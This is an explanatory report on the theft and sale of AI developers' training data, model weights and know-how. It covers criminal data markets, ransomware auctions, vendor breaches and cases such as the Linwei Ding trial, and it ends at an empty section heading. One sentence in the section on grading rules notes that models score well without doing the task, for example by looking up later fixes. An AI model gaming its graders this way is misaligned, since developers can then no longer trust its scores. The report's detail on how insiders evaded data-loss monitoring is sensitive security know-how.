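# The trade in stolen corporate AI training data

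## What corporate AI training data is and why thieves want it

Corporate AI training data is the non-public material that a company uses to train, adjust or test its AI models, such as expert-written examples, rules for grading answers and sets of test questions. A developer's other model assets include training code, configuration files, internal research notes and weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). All of these assets, including the data, cost a great deal to make and almost nothing to copy. In the spring of 2026, the extortion group Lapsus$ offered for sale what it said were four terabytes of files from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta; Mercor confirmed a breach but did not answer questions about the group's claims, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*.

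### What a developer makes on the way to a model

A large language model begins as a program full of random numbers. In the first stage of training, which developers call pretraining, the model is shown text and its numbers are adjusted until it predicts the next word well. Most of this text has little value to a thief because anyone can collect it again. Developers scraped most of the web many training runs ago, as Kannegieter points out in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*. Text that was never public can be valuable. In August 2026 Sina reported in *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* that Mercor was looking for failed or acquired start-ups in order to buy their code, Slack messages, email, Google Drive files and recordings of Zoom meetings, at prices of up to hundreds of thousands of dollars. A thief who copies such an archive gets the same records without anyone's consent. The records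 probably stay useful as they age, since a model can still learn from an old email thread how an office handles a contract or an angry customer.

Pretraining leaves a model that can continue almost any text but is still unreliable at specialised work. To improve it, developers pay for expert-written examples, mostly through data vendors, which recruit people to write, label or grade training data. Mercor's recruits range from interventional radiologists to corporate lawyers, and Kannegieter puts its payments to them at more than $1.5 million a day. A buyer can easily use stolen examples, because they are mostly text that it can add to the examples it already trains on, a simple method known as supervised fine-tuning. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at developers and vendors for the research group Epoch AI, heard from one founder that trailing developers lean towards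 this method because large-scale alternatives are hard to get working. So the companies with the most reason to want a rival's examples may also be the best placed to use them. The examples lose their value once the buyer's own model has the skill, which could take a long time for a company well behind the leaders.

Preference ratings come from people who read two answers by the same model and mark the better one. The developer uses many such ratings to train a second model to predict which answers raters will prefer, then uses its predictions to train the first. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A rival with the ratings could imitate the tone and caution of a competitor's model. But the ratings probably become outdated faster than expert examples do, because they compare one model's answers and its successor makes different mistakes. The written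 instructions that tell raters what to prefer should stay useful longer, because they record what the developer is aiming for.

Grading rules matter most in a newer kind of training, in which a model attempts a task many times and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a program that runs tests or another model that applies a written rubric, and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Barber and Denain heard prices of $200 to $2,000 for a single task, with $20,000 possible for complex software work, and about $300,000 for a faithful replica of a product such as Slack for running tasks. Much of the work goes into the grader. Models find ways to score well without doing the job, for instance by looking up the later fix in a project's history, and a builder needs many rounds of repair to close such gaps. A thief who steals a finished grader avoids that work.

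A task is useful only within a band of difficulty, because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. Several of the people who spoke to Barber and Denain wanted a starting success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, and a developer might discard a task once the rate reaches about 70 percent. A task that a leading developer has just discarded may therefore suit a developer a generation behind. Anyone who trains on a stolen task still has to pay for the computing. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates this at $480 per task per training run, assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one) at $15 per million tokens, or $2,400 if the task is used in five runs. Mechanize sells such tasks, so it has an interest in making them look cheap beside the computing. If its estimate is right, a buyer who gets a $200-to-$2,000 task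 for nothing saves between 8 and 45 percent of the combined cost of the task and the computing for five runs.

A test set is a collection of questions that a developer keeps out of training to measure what a model has learned. If a rival trains on the answers, its scores overstate its model's ability, and once the questions circulate, the owner can no longer rely on the test either. Secrecy seems to matter. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with the best closed ones on 17 benchmarks. The open models trailed by roughly four to six months on the nine public tests and by eight to ten months on the eight private ones. One possible explanation is that developers train, knowingly or not, towards the tests they can see. But the private tests may just measure different abilities, and 17 benchmarks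 is a small sample.

Training code and the know-how around it are harder to value. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, examines the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some can be explained in a few sentences and overheard on a phone call, while others run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Both kinds can be reused, because a better training method helps with every later model. But whoever applies it needs computing power, data and engineers, so a thief without these can only sell it on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that such an advantage lasts from weeks to years, depending on how soon the field moves past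 it and how soon somebody else has the same idea.

Weights are the end product of training, and a thief can use them immediately. Anyone with the file, compatible software and enough hardware can run and adjust the model, and the developer can no longer refuse requests or watch for misuse. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) called weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation's work. However, they lose value quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight models had trailed the closed leaders by an average of four months in 2026, as of May, and in October they trailed by six to seven months in hacking skills. After that lag, a buyer can download a comparable model for free. Lawful paid access also gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the cost of solving one set of mathematics problems fell 24.5-fold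 a year, and the cost of solving a harder set fell about threefold.

This is partly why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some training methods more strategically valuable than any single model. A stolen method can help its holder build several models, rather than just use one. Someone who steals a model can still infer some of the methods behind it by studying its weights. A rival can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, to copy a good deal without stealing any files.

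### Who holds the copies

Developers keep their code in repositories, which are shared stores of a project's files and their past versions. The know-how is also on researchers' hard drives, in documents and chat tools, and in people's heads. Many developers and vendors also keep datasets and models with a cloud host, a company that rents out computers and storage, so the files are on machines their owner does not control.

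Programs reach those machines with access keys, strings of characters that a program presents in place of a password. A service often cannot distinguish a key's owner from someone who copied it. Programmers sometimes leave keys in configuration files or in a repository, where a thief who came for the code can find them and use them to enter other systems. An infostealer is malware that copies passwords, access keys and session cookies (the small files that keep a user logged in) from an infected computer. One infected laptop, which may belong to a contractor working from home, can therefore give a thief access to a company's storage without an attack on the company's own servers.

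Software suppliers may hold none of the data, but their code runs next to it. In a supply-chain attack, the thief breaks in through software or a supplier that the victim trusts. Mercor called itself one of thousands of companies affected by malicious code in LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI services. The security news site BeyondMachines said the code was built to steal login keys, cloud credentials and keys to AI services. Theft does not require malware. The experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human intelligence work and weaknesses in staff and procedure as highly feasible routes for attackers at every level of skill. These routes include an employee giving too much away in casual conversation.

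Data vendors deserve the most attention because each holds material from many developers. To get examples that help, a developer has to show the vendor where its model falls short. Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025) explained that customers of Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, often gave it proprietary data and prototype products for its workers to use. In June 2025, Meta moved to take a 49 percent stake in Scale. Google had spent some $150 million with Scale the year before and planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Within days of Meta's move, according to Reuters' sources, Google was preparing to leave, and Microsoft and xAI were backing away. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was also phasing out its work with Scale. The companies feared that Meta would learn their research priorities and road maps.

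Nobody had alleged a theft, but a thief inside such a vendor could see what these companies did not want Meta to see, and could sell it to any of them or to someone else. A break-in is not always necessary. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reported that Scale kept project papers for three rival developers in online documents that anyone with the link could open.

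A theft does more harm to a customer that bought its data exclusively. A vendor can sell the same tasks to several developers or, for roughly four to five times as much, to only one. If shared tasks are stolen, each customer loses little that its rivals could not already buy, but a customer whose exclusive tasks are stolen loses the exclusivity it paid for. Some developers have responded by building more of their training material themselves, partly to keep their priorities confidential. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, told Reuters in June 2025, nine months before Mercor's own breach, that many developers wanted to hire data labellers in-house, which would keep their data secure.

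### Workers' data, developers' secrets and the examples themselves

A single breach of a vendor can cause three distinct losses that affect different people, though news reports tend to call everything stolen "training data".

Personal data about workers includes résumés, identity documents and recorded interviews. It is useful to fraudsters who have no interest in AI, and it stays useful for a long time because people cannot change their faces. At least seven class actions followed the Mercor breach, over the alleged exposure of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers, according to an article on the site of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A developer's secrets are its instructions to raters, its unreleased products and the list of skills it is paying to improve. Stealing these from a vendor harms the developers who are its customers, and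 the harm fades as their plans change. The owner of stolen training examples still has its copy and can keep training on it. It loses only its exclusive use of them, and only if the thief finds a buyer able to use the files. One screenshot can contain all three kinds of data: a contractor's name, a customer's unreleased model and the example in progress.

Sellers of stolen data advertise on the dark web, the part of the internet reachable only through special software that hides the location of both visitor and site. They also advertise on criminal forums, message boards where members trade stolen data, passwords and tools, some of which are on the ordinary web. Extortion groups also run leak sites, where they name victims, post samples and threaten to publish or sell the rest. A dark auction is an offer of stolen data to competing buyers in any of these places, although in many so-called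 auctions the seller sets a fixed price or takes the best offer.

In each case the seller describes the data, so the sizes and categories deserve a close look. In the Mercor listing, as BeyondMachines summarised it, Lapsus$ offered 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database with résumés and personal data, and three terabytes of stored files such as video interviews and identity documents. Those items account for the whole four terabytes, and by the seller's description more than three quarters of it is data about people. Any expert-written examples would have to be in the code or the stored files. Kannegieter, who thinks the breach could affect competition between the United States and China, could not tell how many there were.

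## How stolen data was sold before AI companies became targets, up to 2024

When Lapsus$ advertised Mercor's files by size and category, it followed practices that payment card thieves had developed some twenty years earlier. A thief with thousands of card numbers had more than one person could use, and turning them into cash took different skills from stealing them, so it made sense to sell them. Buyers and sellers worked out ways to deal with strangers they could neither trust nor sue. Extortion groups later used much the same methods to sell whole archives of company files, apparently with less success.

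### From card numbers to infected computers

In *SoK*, Marjanov and Hutchings of the University of Cambridge reviewed 65 papers on stolen-data markets published since 2010 and coded 31 of them in detail. Some of the oldest markets ran on chat channels, where buyers had little way to learn whether a seller had recently cheated someone. Forums, which dominated the early 2010s, kept old posts and buyers' complaints visible. The main goods were card details. A "dump", the data on a card's magnetic stripe, cost $56 on average on forums that researchers watched between 2004 and 2007, and the median price between 2015 and 2019 was $14. Because one figure is a mean and the other a median, the fall may be smaller than it looks, but Marjanov and Hutchings do see a slight downward drift in prices, which they attribute to the large supply.

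In the late 2010s much of the trade moved from forums to paste sites, where anyone can post plain text, and then to the messaging service Telegram and dedicated shops, some of them on the ordinary web. Police raids on forums probably sped this up. The range of goods also widened from cards to logins and personal records. Lykousas, Koutsokostas and colleagues (2021), in *The Cynicism of Modern Cybercrime*, followed links from two hacking-related forums to a single shop-hosting service and found 2,906 shops with 64,726 products, at a median price of $5. Europol's *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025) still describes specialised platforms as a common outlet for stolen accounts and card details.

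Genesis Market, which opened in March 2018, sold access to infected computers. Buyers got each victim's passwords and cookies, along with a "fingerprint", the set of details a website uses to recognise a familiar device. Genesis supplied its own browser to load them, so that a bank or email service would mistake the buyer for the account's owner. Buyers could search by country and type of account. According to the US Department of Justice's *Criminal Marketplace Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, the market had offered data from more than 1.5 million computers, with over 80 million logins, by the time police forces in more than a dozen countries shut it down in April 2023. The department also called Genesis one of the most prolific "initial access brokers", which sell attackers a way into a network.

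A way in was cheap. Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley (2023), in *Malware Finances and Operations*, copied Genesis's listing pages between April 2019 and May 2022 and collected about 480,000 infected computers. The median asking price was $5, and 91 percent of the prices fell between $1 and $20. When they fitted a line to the prices, it started at $6.26 and rose by five cents for each service to which the computer held a login. The victim's country made no difference. On pricing this crude, a contractor's laptop with a key to a company's storage could have cost about as much as a teenager's gaming computer with a similar number of accounts. (By 2026 the trade in logins had reached AI services too.)

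Stolen logins are easy to sell because a buyer can quickly find out whether one works and loses only a few dollars if it doesn't. They also go stale. In one experiment that Marjanov and Hutchings describe, researchers leaked fake social media accounts, and 80 percent of the recorded logins came within a month. A single company's files are harder to sell because they cost far more and a buyer may need weeks to find out what is in them.

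### Leak sites and the first auctions

Ransomware is malware that scrambles a victim's files so that the attacker can charge for the key that restores them. This works badly against a company with good backups, so by 2020 many ransomware groups were also copying the files and using leak sites to pressure victims. Lawrence Abrams, editor of the computer security site BleepingComputer, told Krebs on Security (2020) that some groups charged twice, once for the key and once for a promise to delete the copies.

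At the start of June 2020, the group behind the REvil ransomware added an auction page to its leak site. The first lot was three databases and more than 22,000 files from a Canadian agricultural company that REvil said had declined to pay. Bidding started at $50,000. Groups had offered victims' data for sale before, as *Agromart's data up for auction* (2020) pointed out, but REvil's auction system was new because the thieves ran it themselves. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' computer emergency team, listed the prices in *Ransomware & auctions* (2020). The Canadian files had a "blitz price" of $100,000, which would end the auction at once. Files from an American food distributor started at $100,000, with a blitz price of $200,000. REvil had also proposed an opening bid of $1 million for Madonna's files, which it had stolen from an entertainment law firm, but that auction had not happened by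 early June.

Other lots that month were closer to the assets an AI developer holds. ATM Marketplace's *Debit card data auctioned on dark web* (2020) reported that files from the debit card provider Interacard, starting at $100,000, included technical documents and firmware for payment terminals. Another lot came from an intellectual property law firm and reportedly covered new technologies and unfiled patents. Security analysts quoted in Vumetric's *REvil Ransomware Gang Adds Auction Feature for Stolen Data* (2020) thought that competitors, or even a state, might want it. Fraudsters have no use for unfiled patents, so the price of such a lot depended on whether a company or government was willing to buy from criminals.

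It is unclear whether REvil expected to find a buyer. Abrams thought the auctions might be another way to push victims into negotiating, since a company that sees strangers bidding for its files may be more inclined to pay. Krebs on Security also reported the view that ransomware groups were short of money because the pandemic had left victims less able to pay. A high starting price fits either explanation. CERT-EU's list, drawn up on 4 June, contains asking prices but no winning bids.

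Rhysida, a ransomware group, broke into the British Library in October 2023. On 20 November it opened a seven-day auction of the stolen data with a price of 20 bitcoins, then about £600,000. Rhysida promised to sell to a single buyer, with "no reselling", according to Computing's *Rhysida threatens dark web auction of British Library data*. If nobody bid, it would release the data. After the deadline Rhysida published 573 gigabytes, more than 490,000 files, and described them as the 90 percent it had been unable to sell, according to Computer Weekly's *Rhysida gang stole hundreds of gigabytes of British Library data*.

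Rhysida implied that it had sold a tenth of the data it stole from the British Library, but the library's own figures give little support to this. *Learning lessons from the cyber-attack* (2024), the library's report, put the theft at about 600 gigabytes and just under half a million documents, and Rhysida had published nearly all of that. The comparison is not conclusive, because the library may have counted the documents in the published files, which would exclude anything the group held back. The library confirmed that it had paid the attackers nothing and had no contact with them.

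The library's review also indicates what a winning bidder would have received. About 60 percent of the copied content came from the network drives of the finance, technology and personnel teams, which the attackers copied in full. The other 40 percent or so came from a search for file and folder names containing words such as "passport" and "confidential", and included staff members' private files. The attackers also copied 22 databases. A buyer looking for something in particular would have had to search all of this, with no assurance that it was there.

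In December 2023 Rhysida held another auction, this time of data stolen from Insomniac Games, a Sony studio. It asked for about $2 million, again with a seven-day deadline, and would have accepted a bid from anyone, including Sony. After the deadline it released 1.67 terabytes, or more than 1.3 million files, which Cyber Daily's *Snikt! Rhysida dumps more than a terabyte of Insomniac Games' internal data* (2023) gave as 98 percent of the stolen data. The files included designs for an unreleased Wolverine game and a contract for two more games with deadlines as late as 2033. Axios' *Hackers leak game plans in Insomniac Games breach* (2023) described some of them as among the studio's most valuable assets. Rhysida claimed to have sold the other 2 percent, perhaps 34 gigabytes, and Rock Paper Shotgun's *Hackers share over 1.6 terabytes of Insomniac data, including employee personal information*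 attributed that claim to the group. Rhysida may have withheld those files and called them sold so that future victims would believe in its auctions.

A rival studio could have bid for Insomniac's plans for the next decade, but Rhysida said nearly all the files went unsold. This is probably the best precedent from before 2025 for an open sale of a technology company's secrets. It is only one case, though, and games companies may be more cautious buyers than some AI developers.

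### A sale from listing to release

Hutchings and Holt (2015), in *Crime Script Analysis of the Online Stolen Data Market*, read 13 English- and Russian-language forums and divided the trade into stages, from setting up the software to completing a deal and leaving the market. They found people selling tools for stealing data, the data itself, and services for turning it into money. A sale of company files involves fewer people and follows a fairly regular sequence.

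The seller first posts a listing that names the victim, describes the files by type and size, gives a price or an opening bid, and usually includes a sample. Rhysida posted passport scans to show that it had breached Insomniac, and the British Library confirmed that documents from its personnel department had leaked at about the time the auction opened. A genuine sample proves that the seller has those files, but it is weak evidence about the rest because the seller chose it. Some sellers announce breaches that never happened and offer recycled or invented records as proof.

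Buyers look at who is selling. Marjanov and Hutchings list ways forums help them do this, including ratings, written feedback, moderators who check the data, entrance fees and a requirement that an existing member vouch for each newcomer. New sellers have no record and struggle to make a first sale, so they offer small deals and free samples, write unusually full descriptions and use the right slang. An extortion group holding its first auction has a different kind of reputation. Its earlier leaks prove that it breaks into companies and publishes files, but they show little about how it treats paying customers.

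Forums can offer escrow, in which the buyer pays an administrator who passes the money to the seller once the goods arrive. REvil's auction site had no escrow, since REvil was both the seller and the operator. Bidders registered separately for each auction and paid a deposit of 10 percent of the starting price in Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to be hard to trace. The deposit was refundable unless the bidder won and then failed to pay. This protected REvil from fake bids, but buyers had no equivalent protection. The security firm Cyberint, quoted by Threatpost, noted that a winner who received nothing could not reverse the payment.

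The group then sets a deadline. REvil gave bidders for the Interacard files less than four days, and Rhysida allowed a week in both its sales. That gives a buyer very little time to assess half a million files, but it is long enough to frighten the victim. When the deadline passes, the group hands the files to a bidder or publishes them. Publishing earns nothing directly, but the next victim would take the threat less seriously if the group let deadlines pass without acting.

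### What the buyer is paying for

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) described a difficulty in selling information. Buyers cannot tell what information is worth to them until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay. Lawful sellers manage this problem with patents, confidentiality agreements and courts, which thieves cannot use.

How much this matters depends on the goods. Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, argues that a buyer can often know beforehand whether information is relevant, so the main doubt is whether the seller has it and will hand it over. That fits bulk data fairly well. A developer that wants its model to draft better contracts knows that ten thousand examples written by lawyers would be relevant, and can inspect fifty without reducing the value of the other 9,950. The argument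 fits much less well for a training method that can be explained in a few sentences, because a sample may reveal the whole method. Even when the data is relevant, many of the examples may be careless or wrong, and the buyer may find out only after training on them.

Dishonest sellers lower the price that honest sellers can get. A 2014 RAND study, cited by Marjanov and Hutchings, put the share of cheats, or "rippers", among sellers in the lower tier of markets at 30 percent. If a buyer facing those odds cannot tell which sellers are cheats and gets nothing from them, an offer of goods worth $1,000 is worth only $700 to that buyer. A seller who really has the goods may then prefer to go elsewhere, which raises the proportion of cheats among those who stay. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the slang for a bad used car. *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), a Microsoft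 technical report by Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio, applied the idea to the chat-channel markets and questioned whether as much money changed hands there as people supposed. By this reasoning, the best goods should go to buyers the thief already knows.

Exclusivity brings a further discount. Suppose a set of training data is worth $1,000,000 to a developer that alone has it and $200,000 if rivals have it too, and that the developer sees a 50 percent chance that the seller will sell it again. These figures are only illustrative. The most the developer should pay is

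0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $200,000 = $600,000.

The general form is (1 − p) × E + p × S, where p is the chance of resale, E is the data's value if it stays exclusive, and S is its value if it is shared. The result is an upper limit because the formula leaves out the risks that the data is fake or never arrives, and the legal risk of buying it.

A 50 percent chance of resale may be too low an estimate, because the seller keeps a copy after the first sale and could get up to $200,000 for it from the next buyer. Only the seller's reputation discourages a resale, and reputations on these sites don't last long. The group behind REvil, for example, had run an earlier ransomware, GandCrab, until May 2019 before carrying on under the new name. A buyer who is certain of a resale would pay at most $200,000. The seller may then do better not to promise exclusivity, since three open sales at $200,000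 bring in as much as one supposedly exclusive sale at $600,000, provided that the data keeps its shared value with three holders. A thief can also list the same files again, as happened in 2026 with code from the French AI developer Mistral.

Threatening to release stolen files for free puts pressure on the victim but lowers what bidders will pay. In the same example, suppose the developer expects no other bidder and knows that the group will publish whatever it cannot sell. The developer can get a copy worth up to $200,000 for nothing by waiting a week, so it should now pay no more than $400,000 to be the sole owner. Anyone who wanted the British Library's files and did not mind sharing them did best by waiting. A rival bidder would make waiting risky, because anyone who waits could end up with nothing, but sellers of company files seem to have had trouble finding even one.

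Unlike other buyers, the victim already has the data and pays to keep it from others. But the seller cannot prove that every copy is gone, so a promise of deletion has the same weakness as Rhysida's promise of "no reselling".

### What researchers have counted

The largest attempt to measure sales was a project at Georgia State University and the University of South Florida. For *A Depiction and Classification of the Stolen Data Market Ecosystem* (2023), Howell, Fisher and colleagues used software to copy the stolen-data listings on 30 dark-web markets every week for eight months from September 2020. They reported 2,158 vendors, 96,672 listings and 632,207 sales worth just over $140 million in their summary for The Conversation, *Darknet markets generate millions in revenue selling stolen personal data*. Two markets accounted for about 88 percent of the money, while the median market took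 $95,509. Howell and colleagues classed only three markets as both financially successful and stable.

The number of sales is probably more reliable than the revenue. Dividing the revenue by the number of sales gives about $222 a sale, while a study of listings in 2022 that Marjanov and Hutchings cite found an average asking price of $15. Bulk lots could explain some of the difference. Price increases could too, if vendors raised prices after making most of their sales and the estimate multiplied total sales by the later price. Asking prices can also mislead because some listings aren't real products. The most expensive items that Lykousas and colleagues checked by hand included shop rules and contact details, which vendors had listed as products costing $500 or more.

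Ouellet, also at Georgia State, studied how vendors moved from market to market. *The network of online stolen data markets* (2022) found that shared vendors connected almost every market to the others, and that the network kept its shape after a police operation. Closing one site may therefore do little to reduce the supply. Nurmi and colleagues are more hopeful about closing a wholesaler such as Genesis, which they consider the weakest link in the trade in infected computers. They linked Genesis to malware by matching unusual combinations of services in leaked infostealer logs against its listings. Of 2,116 computers distinctive enough to match, 106 appeared in both. The true overlap must be larger, since the test could identify only the most unusual victims.

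Their Genesis dataset covers about a third of the 1.5 million computers the Justice Department counted, partly because the copying started a year after the market opened and stopped a year before police closed it. That is good coverage for the field. Marjanov and Hutchings worked out opening and closing dates for 46 markets and found that they lasted 78 months on average, or 48 excluding those still running, and that newer markets tended to be shorter-lived. A typical study covered about 17 percent of a market's life, usually somewhere in the middle, so researchers know little about how markets collapse. Of the 56 markets named in the studies, only 14 appeared in more than one, so it is difficult to check the studies against each other.

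The studies are also limited by language. English-language markets appear in 29 of the 31, Russian in 12 and German in three. Yet one study of hijacked Google accounts traced most of the hijackers to China, Ivory Coast, Malaysia, Nigeria and South Africa. A Chinese-language market for company files could have run throughout the period without appearing in any of these studies.

The data that thieves take also differs from the data that turns up for sale. Breaches of hospitals are common and costly, but Marjanov and Hutchings found surprisingly little research documenting medical records on the markets. They found no evidence of data from deliberate theft of intellectual property, industrial espionage or state hacking, and suggest that such data may pass through a more closed trade. Part of the difference comes from where researchers looked. The review sorts markets into forums, paste sites,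 shops and messaging services, with no category for leak sites such as the one where REvil offered firmware and unfiled patents.

Private sales are the larger omission. *Open-Source Intelligence in Online Stolen Data Markets*, a summary of the Georgia State project from CINA, a research centre at George Mason University, describes a dataset drawn from public markets. Web scraping cannot record a deal between a thief and a buyer who already know each other, and the risks of cheating and resale give both of them reason to deal privately when the data is valuable. The lack of evidence could also mean that there were few such deals. Rhysida's failure to sell most of Insomniac's files is weak evidence of this, but the studio's plans were offered to anyone, with a week's notice, which may be a poor guide to what a thief could get from one interested rival.

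## Thefts and leaks from AI companies, 2022 to 2025

None of the best-known thefts from AI companies between 2022 and 2025 led to a documented sale, and Rhysida found no buyer for most of what it took from Insomniac. Outsiders mostly gave the files away, while employers alleged that insiders copied them before leaving for a new employer or their own start-up. A criminal trial tested Google's case against one engineer, but much of what xAI and Scale AI have described consists of allegations in civil lawsuits.

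### Files given away

Nvidia, whose chips train most large AI models, learned of a break-in on 23 February 2022. The attack had probably happened earlier that week, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms company data was stolen in cyberattack last week* (2022). Lapsus$ took credit on 24 February. SecurityWeek reported that the group claimed to have more than a terabyte of data and began publishing it on Telegram. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*, Nvidia acknowledged the loss of employee credentials and "some" proprietary information, but did not say how much data was taken or how the thieves got in.

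The published files included source code for DLSS, Nvidia's software for sharpening video-game images with a neural network, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms Hackers Stole Intellectual Property As DLSS Source Code Leaks Online*. Lapsus$ threatened to leak more unless Nvidia made its drivers open-source, according to a report carried by techyes. Anyone on Telegram could download the code, so it's hard to see how a thief could have sold it to a rival. Have I Been Pwned's *NVIDIA Data Breach* counted more than 70,000 employee email addresses with password hashes (scrambled forms of the passwords), and hackers cracked many of the hashes and passed them around. In August 2023 a London jury found that two teenagers had taken part in the group's attacks, so the Lapsus$ that offered Mercor's files in 2026 may have had different members.

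In October 2022 a finished image-generation model leaked from Anlatan, a small US company that runs NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories with AI. Anlatan had added the image generator to NovelAI on 3 October, and within days it announced that someone had broken into its code repositories. The model and the code around it were soon circulating for free. That November, Anlatan (2022) sent the code-hosting site GitHub a takedown notice for a repository that linked to the leaked software and contained some of Anlatan's internal code. It was the second time Anlatan had caught the same user distributing its work, and the notice listed 23 further copies that other users had made. The repository's name advertised a version for graphics cards with little memory, so people were evidently already adapting the model to ordinary home computers, from which a takedown notice could not remove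 it.

Meta's LLaMA weights leaked without any reported break-in. Meta announced the language model in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, somebody posted a link to a full copy on the message board 4chan. Presumably one of the approved researchers had passed the files on. By mid-March, a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop. Meta sent takedown notices but went on approving researchers. In July it released the next version, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most companies to use it commercially. It isn't clear whether the leak influenced that decision. A buyer of stolen LLaMA weights would have had about five months before Meta offered a better model for free.

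In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023, but they did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed the person had no ties to a foreign government. No copy of the discussions has surfaced for sale. Of the outside thefts, this one came closest to know-how that a rival could use without the original files, and it is also the one with the least public information.

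### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, worked on the software that lets thousands of chips act as one supercomputer for training AI models. He pasted text and screenshots from internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google account, beginning on 21 May 2022, according to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024). Prosecutors first counted more than 500 confidential files and later more than 1,000. The Wire China reported from the trial that he had uploaded over 14,000 pages by December 2023. The government considered 2,425 of them to contain trade secrets. They covered chip designs, the software that manages the chips, and networking hardware. None of it was training data, and a buyer would have needed a data centre full of chips to build anything with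 it.

Google logged uploads and ran software meant to spot confidential files leaving its network, either of which might have caught him. But pasting the text into Notes stripped out details that the software relied on, such as the author's identifier and the folder a document came from, a member of Google's security team testified. Google's software for tracking uploads and downloads also logged six million events a day, which probably made his activity harder to spot.

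Google also compared the apparent locations of employees' badges and laptops, and a mismatch should have triggered an alert. An intern swiped Ding's badge at the California office while he was in China looking for investors, but Google did not flag that his laptop was connecting from China. The intern testified that Ding had not told her why he was travelling, and that it was not unusual for colleagues to swipe in for each other after the company began requiring office attendance in 2023.

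In early December 2023 Google noticed that Ding had uploaded another 66 files. Some held information about employees, so the security team suspected that he was planning to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding said he had no other job, although by then he was running his own start-up, Zhisuan, and had pitched it to investors in Beijing two weeks earlier. He signed an affidavit saying he had deleted all the confidential material he held, and the investigator closed the case without discovering the earlier uploads. At the end of the month somebody outside the company told Google about the Beijing pitch. Google cut off his access within an hour and reviewed his past activity, 19 months after the first upload. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

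Ding seems to have used the files, or at least his access to them, as a qualification. In June 2022 a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month. In his slides at the Beijing event, he promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. MiraclePlus, a start-up programme with a standard deal of $300,000 for 7 percent of a company, organised the event. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone or had opened the notes after uploading them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, they did show that he downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023. An expert witness for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system, or even parts of it, from the documents. That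 is a paid expert's opinion, but investors had a similar complaint about the venture that Ding and Rongshu's chairman pitched in April 2023. One firm turned them down because the pitch left too many technical points unexplained.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intention to benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, during the months of copying, that China's government would benefit, as Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reported. Timing seems to have mattered, because some of the government's strongest evidence, such as Ding's application to a Shanghai talent programme, dated from the end of 2023, long after the copying had ended. Chhabria called the theft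 "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in that ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but at sentencing on 1 September he described it as a "systematic, brazen effort".

The judge sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and about $189,000 in restitution and other payments. She thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for what Ding had done, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). That argument is awkward for Google to answer because nobody showed that a competitor had received the files, and Google still had its own copies.

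Ding is appealing, and the Justice Department wants the espionage counts reinstated, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). In October 2026, the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three linked companies. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. MiraclePlus denied having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

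### Allegations by xAI and Scale AI

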